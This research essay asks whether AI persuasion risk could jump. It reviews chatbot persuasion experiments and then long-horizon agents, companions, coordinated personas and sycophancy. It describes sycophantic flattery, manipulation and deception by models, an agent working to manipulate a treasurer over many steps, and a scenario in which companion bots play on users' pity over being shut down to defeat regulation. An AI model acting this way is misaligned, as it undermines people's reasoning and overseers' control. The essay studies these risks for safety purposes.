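# Could AI persuasion risk jump? Long-horizon agents, companions, coordinated personas and sycophantic trust

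## What persuasion experiments measure and what would count as a jump

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Researchers study it mainly through experiments in which people rate their opinion on a public question before and after chatting with a model for a few minutes. The measured effects have grown fairly smoothly as models have improved. If this trend continues, next year's systems should be somewhat more persuasive than this year's, and people should have time to react. But the trend comes only from short chats between people and a model they have no history with, and it may not hold for systems that reach people in other ways.

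Persuasion experiments largely don't cover four settings. In the first, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, could spend weeks trying to persuade one person or institution. It could gather information, try an approach, observe the result and try another.

Companions are AI systems that people return to for friendship, romance or emotional support. The person hearing a companion's opinion already likes the companion and may talk to it every day.

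One operator can also run many AI personas at once, each with its own name and history, and all adjusting to how people respond. A reader who sees forty of them in a week may think that forty independent people agree.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. After months of agreement, a user could trust the model more than the quality of its advice justifies, and whoever controls the model could later use that trust to persuade the user.

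### How an experiment arrives at a number

Suppose that 200 residents of a town join a study about a proposed tram line. Each rates their support from 0 to 100, and both halves of the sample start at an average of 50. A computer then picks 100 of them at random to chat with a model that has instructions to argue for the tram. The other 100, the control group, chat with the same model about cooking. Afterwards the tram group averages 62 and the cooking group 53. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages:

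62 − 53 = 9 percentage points

The cooking group rose by three points although nobody argued with them. Perhaps the local paper ran a story that morning, or people answer differently the second time. Random assignment makes it likely that the tram group drifted by about the same amount, so the researchers subtract those three points from the tram group's change. Effects on actions are also measured by comparing the groups. If 40 of 100 people in one group sign a petition and 25 of 100 in the other do, the effect is 15 percentage points. If the researchers call everybody back after a month and the nine-point gap has shrunk to three, retention is one third.

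An average shift of nine points among 100 people could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that 18 people moved fifty and the other 82 didn't move. The difference matters a lot to someone worried about harm to a vulnerable minority.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used nearly this design with 14,779 British adults. Their control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and conversations lasted seven minutes on average. They recorded what people thought of a petition and whether they signed it with a real name and email address. They found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so an opinion score may be a poor guide to what people do.

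*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used a different kind of control group. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging at least five rounds of messages with a model. Instead of chatting, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one side. This design measures what conversation adds to one-sided reading, whereas the cooking-style control measures the full difference between having a persuasive conversation and not having one. Two teams could therefore test the same model and report different numbers just because their control groups differed, and a trend line combining their results would be of little use.

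Both designs also supply attention, which is scarce outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk to the model, and they caution that such engagement may be hard to obtain at scale. They suggest that the main bottleneck for AI that aims to change behaviour may be getting people to engage at all, with the choice of rhetorical technique mattering less. If they are right, a companion that people seek out every evening could have far more influence than a survey chatbot, even if the companion argues no better.

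### Fair means and foul

A nine-point effect can come from good evidence or from a trick. Akbulut and colleagues use persuasion as the broad category for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion means offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation means deliberately bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

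Suppose a salesman wants a customer to move her savings into a fund. If he shows her the fees and past returns, he is persuading her rationally. If he plays on her fear of ending up poor so that she signs before thinking it over, he is manipulating her, and if he falsely tells her that the offer closes tonight, he is also deceiving her. If he puts the fund at the top of the form, he is nudging her, and if he freezes her account until she agrees, he is coercing her.

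The DeepMind team also separates two kinds of harm. On their account, manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it does not respect the person's ability to deliberate. Its outcome is harmful only when the manipulation works and the change is against the person's interest. So they count a model's manipulative cues separately from the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call that change "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy", because fair and unfair parts of the same conversation may both have contributed to it. An effect in percentage points is therefore never evidence of manipulation by itself.

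Their definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, which is a problem for two of the four settings, companions and sycophancy. A model that flatters people because users rewarded flattery during training may weaken their judgement even though nobody planned it. For these settings, it is more useful to define manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

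"Superpersuasion" means persuasion well beyond what humans manage, but people who argue about whether it is possible often have different things in mind. In the narrow sense, an AI changes someone's mind by argument and rhetoric alone. In the broad sense, it gets its way by any means a message can carry, including bribes, threats and lies.

The economist Bryan Caplan is sceptical of superpersuasion in the narrow sense. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* quotes him as confident that no intelligence, however great, could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. Its author largely agrees, and describes levels of persuasion that range from a subhuman persuader through the ordinary salesman and the charismatic leader to hypnotic influence and complete control of a person's behaviour. The highest level the author expects to be possible is something like a charismatic leader who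 tailors their appeal to each of a great many people.

The same essay also raises an objection that applies at much lower levels of persuasion. A lot of human persuasion is an exchange of favours. An employer can offer money and status, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, but intelligence alone provides none of these things. The essay also replies that very good advice is itself a favour, and that people who already run much of their lives on a chatbot's advice have made it a trusted authority.

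*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes an informal experiment on the play-money betting site Manifold, with human persuaders as a benchmark for later AI. The author, who writes the site's newsletter, invited users to persuade the author to resolve a market "YES" and promised to try hard to resolve it "NO". Over a month, users tried bad ratings, threats, cat pictures and daily messages. On the last day several pledged large donations, and the author, who had initially given the crowd about a one in five chance, gave in. About $4,000 went to charity. The experiment can't show how strong persuasion is in general, because its only subject also set the rules, and the author says it was mostly for fun. It does show why attribution is hard, since if somebody gives a model $10,000 to bribe people with, its success may be due to the money rather than the model's persuasive ability.

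The chat experiments mainly test persuasion in the narrow sense, along with some manipulation. Researchers cannot blackmail or ruin participants, and Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm on ethical grounds. So even if experiments firmly established a limit to how persuasive argument in a chat window can be, we would still know very little about the limits of persuasion in the broad sense.

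### Three meanings of a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess had a discontinuity in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. If the effect in the tram experiment had been rising by one point a year and a new model then added six points at once, that would be a jump of about six years. AI Impacts says it uses judgement to decide how to extend the old trend, and with only a few years of persuasion data, different judgements could give very different results.

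Large jumps do happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts searched specifically for such cases, so the list doesn't show how often ordinary technologies jump. The group considers the base rate extremely low and has found no convincing argument that AI in general will be an exception, though it regards the question as open.

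People who say AI persuasion might jump can mean any of three things. The first is a jump in ability, where a new model scores far above the trend of earlier models on the same persuasion test, perhaps because its developer found a way to train it directly on whether people changed their minds. Repeating the same experiment on each new model would reveal this kind of jump.

Outcomes can also jump when persuasive ability rises only slightly, because a fixed threshold can turn a small gain into a large consequence. For example, a referendum campaign might raise support for a proposal from 48 to 49 per cent and change nothing. If a slightly better campaign raises it from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent, the law changes, even though an experiment on individual voters would show nothing unusual.

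In the remaining case, neither ability nor outcomes jump, but the change looks sudden because earlier measurements are missing. Suppose that companions moved their users' political opinions by two more points each year for five years, and that the first good study appeared at the end of the fifth. It would report ten points, and newspapers would describe a leap, even though the influence had grown steadily. A regulator who learned of all ten points in one week would still have a real problem, but the remedy would have been to measure earlier, and there would be no reason to expect another leap the following year.

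Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by running older models on the new test. If the older models' scores fall on a straight line leading up to the newest model's score, there was no jump in ability. This is fairly easy when the test is a seven-minute chat but much harder for a companion, because nobody can recreate a user's year-long attachment to a model that its developer has withdrawn.

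### Where the worry came from

Two essays set out much of the argument before chatbots were in wide use. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, speculated about AI systems that give any audience the most convincing case for any conclusion. He expected "gradual and slow" progress rather than a jump, with defences improving alongside it and society's collective reasoning getting somewhat worse. But he did not rule out a worse outcome, and one of his arguments describes how a jump could happen. Developers might hold back from building such tools because the work is costly and unethical, while the means to build them kept improving. Once somebody went ahead, others with more money would follow quickly.

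A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas and shifted the emphasis from clever messages to time spent with people. Barnes argued that people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so a short conversation with an untrusted party should seldom change what they do in important ways. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but no campaign can assign a friend to every voter. An AI could spend that much time with everyone, so on this argument it would not need superhuman rhetoric to have a large effect.

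Barnes tried to define success for persuasive AI. A "companion bot" would be moderately competent if a person who could use it freely had about a 50% chance of forming an emotional bond with it after some months, and if it then influenced the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, with its makers in full control of the opinions. An "assistant bot" would gain similar influence by being reliable, because people would find it right about everything they could check and come to trust it over their friends on what they could not. "Highly competent" persuasion meant that about half of people, warned beforehand that the AI might lie to them, would still come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. An opinion rating taken straight after a seven-minute chat would not measure any of these outcomes.

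The essay describes a pessimistic scenario, set ten years ahead, in which governments threaten regulation that AI companies dislike. The companies use their companion bots to turn the public against it by making users feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid" of being modified or shut down. The bots can persuade users through this attachment without arguing about the merits of the law.

Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long horizons. She gave 30 per cent each for the companion and the assistant, and called all three numbers "very made-up". She put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth the size of more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. She thought earlier alarms about social media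 had probably been overblown, so this one should meet a higher standard of evidence. She also noted that political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any, and that only about 5 per cent of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

She also saw a difficulty in building such a system. A developer can easily ask people what they think just after a conversation, but their answers poorly predict what they will believe or do later, and data on lasting change is much harder to collect. She noted that regular use of AI personas would make this data easier to collect, since the developer could track the same person's opinions over time.

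## What one-conversation experiments have found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes one model more persuasive than another. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and largely the same group ran the petition experiments described above. They recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The design resembled the tram example, with chats lasting about nine minutes on average. These chats moved people more than a 200-word message written by the same model. With GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, the chat was 41 per cent more persuasive.

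### A smooth slope with steps in it

A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, and the computing power this takes is a common measure of the model's scale. In post-training, the developer then uses sample conversations and feedback to shape how the model answers. The researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training and compared them with commercial models that companies had post-trained in their own undisclosed ways.

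Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect:

extra effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(factor by which compute grows)

Doubling the compute therefore adds about half a point, and multiplying it by a hundred adds about 3.2 points. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve, which would have picked up a threshold where persuasiveness suddenly jumped, but it predicted the results no better than the straight line. The line covers more than a 10,000-fold range of compute, so if scale were all that mattered, persuasive ability would grow slowly and predictably.

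Gains from post-training don't follow this trend. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. The two apparently have the same size but different post-training, though outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the formula above, achieving that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute. If training compute grew tenfold every two years, that increase would take more than four years, whereas the two versions were released seven months apart.

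Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend used for comparison. Among the commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relation between scale and persuasion. They estimated a gain of 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, but the data were compatible with values from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o, though both are probably much larger. A new commercial model may score a few points above or below its predecessors for reasons unrelated to its size, so one high score is weak evidence that the trend has broken.

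The researchers also tried to produce a jump in persuasiveness. They used 56,283 conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This added 2.32 points to the open models' persuasive effect. Llama 3.1-8B, which has only eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

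The same method added only 0.63 points on average to the commercial models, possibly because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. So a small group with modest resources could use it to catch up with the leading systems, but the experiments don't show that it would make the leading systems much more persuasive. The researchers consider their method a lower bound, because it chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training they tested had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

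### Facts did better than rapport

In each conversation the model was given one of eight instructions. The most effective, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before offering any argument. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds.

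Models were more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasive effect. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. About 62 per cent of its claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the others. Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a side effect. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study, suggests that a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material.

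Tailoring the argument to the person helped much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons, and in some cases also details such as age, party and political knowledge. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The models had only a few survey answers about each person, though, so the result is weak evidence about a system that knows someone well, for example from a year of private messages.

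Deep canvassing, which relies on listening, can apparently work through a chatbot, even if other techniques change opinions more in a nine-minute conversation. In the preprint *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 American adults had an AI-led conversation about either immigration or a neutral topic. Deep canvassing reduced prejudice and raised support for pro-immigration policies, by 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively, and 30 to 40 per cent of this effect remained five weeks later.

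*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall advantage for prompts telling models to use facts over plain prompts, although the fact-based prompt did help Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive model in one of its comparisons. This may be because newer models already supply plenty of facts without being told to, but nobody has shown this. It also reports that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched.

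### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. These people weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policies, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

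The study compared the AI with four groups of human persuaders, three of them chosen for skill or experience. Ordinary crowd workers provided a baseline. The researchers then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 other crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fourth group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

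Afterwards, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. A tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
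| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI that took part in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated an effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best human's was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

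These results fit a gradual rise since 2025. The March version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points that year, and the AI here moved them by about 13. But the studies used different issues, conversation lengths and control groups, so the comparison can't show whether growth has been smooth.

In the second experiment, the researchers also made one group of AI persuaders write about as much as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. Debaters had been writing 54-word replies and taking about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

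Slowing the AI down cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

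The measured advantage of AI over people therefore seems to come mostly from delivering information quickly. In chat experiments, that advantage may have little room to grow, because an AI that already answers in under a second can't get much faster and the reader still has to read every word and can take in only so many facts. This evidence doesn't carry over to trust or attachment, which are different mechanisms. A companion wouldn't gain influence over a lonely user by replying faster, and the limit on how many facts the user can take in wouldn't restrict what it could achieve through affection.

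These results call for some caution because the handicap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues had also told every AI in the first three experiments to argue from information, because their earlier work had found this the best strategy. That made them unlikely to find an AI that won people over by charm.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

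In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the difference was 10.8 points, the figure Clark reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*.

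The reason the AI did so well here is less clear. It had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers asked about, with the largest gap on forming a concrete plan to act. This experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so the finding about speed applies to opinions and may not apply to giving.

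The petition experiments, which the same lead author ran, also suggest that persuading people to act is a separate skill from changing their opinions. In the second experiment, a short conversation made people 19.7 points more likely to sign a real petition. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that arguing from information about the issue, one of the best ways to change opinions, was the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

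The lack of correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing rests on few data points. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. By the usual formula, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But how much participants said they had learned was closely related to the change in opinion (0.87) and unrelated to signing (−0.15), which suggests that the two effects had different causes.

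Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. Someone who agrees that child poverty is a scandal needs only a reason to sign now, not more statistics. An AI that was very good at getting supporters to act could change how many people vote or protest without moving opinion polls.

### How much lasts

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a person who came back for another conversation might still be partly persuaded by the first. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that had not faded after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was only just statistically significant.

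Sheen followed people for longer in *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. He had 632 Americans either discuss legal kidney markets with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, or write a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot argued in favour of the markets. Participants rated the idea on a nine-point scale before the conversation, straight after it, and again 1, 7 and 18 weeks later. Only 350 people remained at the last follow-up.

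The thesis's abstract reports that the overall change persisted at 18 weeks. By then, people who had talked to the chatbot rated kidney markets at 4.27, up from 3.95 at the start, while the control group had hardly moved. But the conversation's effect is how much more the chatbot group changed than the control group. That difference was statistically significant immediately and after one week, but not at 7 or 18 weeks. With only about 85 people left in the control group, Sheen could easily have missed a small lasting effect, so it is unclear whether the conversation still mattered after four months.

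In a second study, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more. Remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, recontacting participants from their contest between AI and expert human persuaders. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations that could be followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

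### What one conversation leaves out

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise research on talking people out of false beliefs for treating persuasion as a short-term change in attitude after a single exposure to messages. Most of their argument applies equally to political experiments. They point out that communication scholars have long understood persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and depends on who the audience thinks is speaking. One person may see a chatbot as an expert and another may see it as a company's mouthpiece, but researchers rarely check which.

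Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that Thomas Costello and colleagues built to argue with believers in conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive for trusting official sources, and others were angry. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may leave with stronger beliefs or a lasting distrust of chatbots. They picked their quotes from participants who resisted, so the quotes don't show how often this happens. But an average effect can hide people whose beliefs strengthened, and a follow-up survey that asks only about the original belief would miss the distrust. They recommend keeping randomised experiments and adding interviews, studies over time and close reading of transcripts.

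The most obvious gap in these experiments is repeated contact. In the contest with expert humans, people could come back for several sessions, but within each experiment every session concerned a different issue, so nobody built up a history with one persuader on one subject. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested sponsored recommendations in a single shopping session, and they say that repeated use could build trust or make shoppers more sceptical. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns with a measure of persuasion after each session, should help researchers study the effects of repeated contact.

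The political experiments also made the chatbot's purpose obvious, because it only argued for a policy. Outside the laboratory, an assistant might spend weeks helping someone with tax forms and recipes, and mention the policy twice. The user would have less reason to be on guard, but the assistant would have far fewer chances to present supporting facts.

The researchers assigned people at random, whereas an operator with a goal would choose whom to target. The evidence suggests that choosing could make persuasion more effective. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, though the second group also had less room to become more favourable. Existing supporters were the better targets for signatures. The small benefit of personalisation is the gain from tailoring a message to a given person, so it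 doesn't measure the gain from picking the right person.

The experiments also lacked a social setting. One of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments told the model to argue that other people agreed, but participants had only the chatbot's claim that they did. In ordinary life, a person might hear the same opinion from several apparent strangers, or hear a friend argue against it.

Finally, everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that these relationships can make messages unusually effective. They caution that AI may not have the same advantage over human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. By the same reasoning, an AI that somebody has confided in for a year might be far more persuasive than the strangers in these studies, even if it made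 only one claim in an evening.

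## How gradual improvement could produce a sudden rise in influence

In single-conversation experiments, a new model usually moves opinions by at most a few points more than its predecessor. Influence outside the laboratory could still rise much faster, because small gains can multiply. If a scheme needs many steps to succeed in a row, a slightly better chance at each step can make the whole scheme much more likely to work. The effects of repeated conversations may also add up, and convinced people may convince others. A company can also put an unchanged model in front of millions of people in a setting nobody has tested. Simple arithmetic describes each route, but the calculations depend on assumptions that may not hold for real people.

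### Plans with many steps

Suppose that somebody gives an AI agent the goal of getting a housing association's treasurer to move its savings into a particular fund. The agent has to find out who the treasurer is, get a reply to a first message, arrange a call, answer a colleague's awkward question and so on, for 20 steps in all. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, a plan of n steps works with probability

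pⁿ

If the success rate of each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the success rate of the 20-step plan rises from about 12 to about 82 per cent. A test of any single step would show only the smaller rise.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest plan that a model can complete half the time. That length is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps, which is about 7 at p = 0.90 and 69 at p = 0.99.

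Raising a model's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent is a bigger improvement than it looks, because it removes nine out of ten failures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the length of task a model can manage is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. The table below assumes that each new generation of models halves the error rate.

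| Success per step | 5-step plan | 20-step plan | 100-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 78% | 28% |
| 99.4% | 97% | 88% | 53% |

No figure is more than about 25 percentage points above the one before it. This is generally true of long plans, because halving the error rate roughly replaces the chance of success with its square root, which can't add much more than 25 points. So for any one target, the danger grows over several generations of models. The change is more abrupt for an operator who tries the 100-step plan on 10,000 treasurers, because the expected number of successes goes from none to about 60, and then to about 800 one generation later.

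The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models, including larger ones, made more errors when their earlier answers contained errors, unless they reasoned in writing before answering.

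Data from longer tasks suggest that the formula is too pessimistic about agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, assembled by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. He found that the results fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task.

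Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of the METR data found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. Under the curve he now prefers, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at about 6 per cent of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1 per cent if its failure rate were constant. For humans who also succeed at half of one-hour tasks, the curve gives about 20 per cent. Ord cautions that another curve fits the data equally well but gives quite different predictions for very short and very long tasks.

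Many social mistakes can also be repaired. A treasurer who ignores one email may answer the next. If an agent recovers from a share c of its failed steps, each step succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c

With c = 0.8, the 20-step plan works 67 per cent of the time at p = 0.90 and 96 per cent at p = 0.99. Agents that are good at repairing mistakes would therefore become dangerous earlier, and later improvements in p would make less difference. But an agent that learned to repair its mistakes would go from 12 to 67 per cent even if p stayed at 0.90. Single-session experiments would miss this change, because they end before the persuader can try another approach. Some mistakes can't be repaired, for instance if the treasurer catches the agent in a lie and rings the police.

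### Conversations that add up

Suppose that each conversation adds e points to somebody's opinion, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

e + re + r²e + … = e ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation has an effect of 10 points and 40 per cent of that remains after a month, which is close to what the 2025 experiments found, monthly conversations would build up to about 17 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 81 per cent remains after a week and 97 per cent after a day. Weekly conversations would then build up to about 52 points and daily ones to more than 300, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

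So effects can't simply add up, at least not for people who talk to an AI every day. The total would stay on the scale if, for example, each conversation closed a fixed share of the remaining distance to 100. Someone who moves from 50 to 60 has covered a fifth of that distance, and the next conversation would cover a fifth of what remains. Under this rule, monthly conversations add up to about 15 points, weekly ones to 28 and daily ones to 45, which puts the daily user at 95. That is still a very large effect, and there is no evidence that people follow this rule either. They might stop moving after the third conversation, when they have heard all the good arguments.

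The effect of a conversation also seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, rather than at a steady rate. If 60 per cent of it disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people after a median of ten months, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, though the two figures come from different studies. If one point of opinion change from every conversation lasted for years, even monthly conversations could eventually change someone's opinion a great deal.

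Evidence on repeated persuasion by AI mostly points to diminishing returns. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and models debated an issue, and both became less likely to shift their positions with each turn. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found a similar decline over a series of questions. In that study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz, most of them while chatting with a persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, and human persuaders were paid for success. On the first question, people went along with the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 13 percentage points more often than with human persuaders. The AI's success rate then fell by about one point per question while the humans' did not decline, leaving the AI about 4 points ahead by the tenth.

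Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite its arguments, they went along with it less often afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent). Catching a human persuader in the same way made no difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a single bad argument makes an AI less persuasive afterwards.

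*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether experience protects people. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in a row with a model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right model 38 per cent.

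People may therefore discount an AI only when they can tell it is wrong, either from feedback or from what they already know. A quiz can give them the answer within minutes, but someone an AI has talked into supporting a tariff may never find out whether its arguments were good. However, Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell with evidence of error, while a good record raised it little. That counts against the idea that each conversation makes the next one more persuasive, though five short conversations can't show what happens over a year.

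Both studies changed the question each time, so they show how a persuader becomes less effective with repetition but provide little evidence about how an opinion on one subject builds up. *Talk2AI* comes closer, because it followed 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. But it had no control group, and it measured persuasion by asking people how much they thought the conversation had changed their minds. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments rather than argue for a fixed position. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only those 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks, so they may have been unusually willing to keep talking to an AI.

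### People who convince others

If each convinced person convinces R others on average, an operator who starts with N people eventually reaches

N × (1 + R + R² + …) = N ÷ (1 − R)

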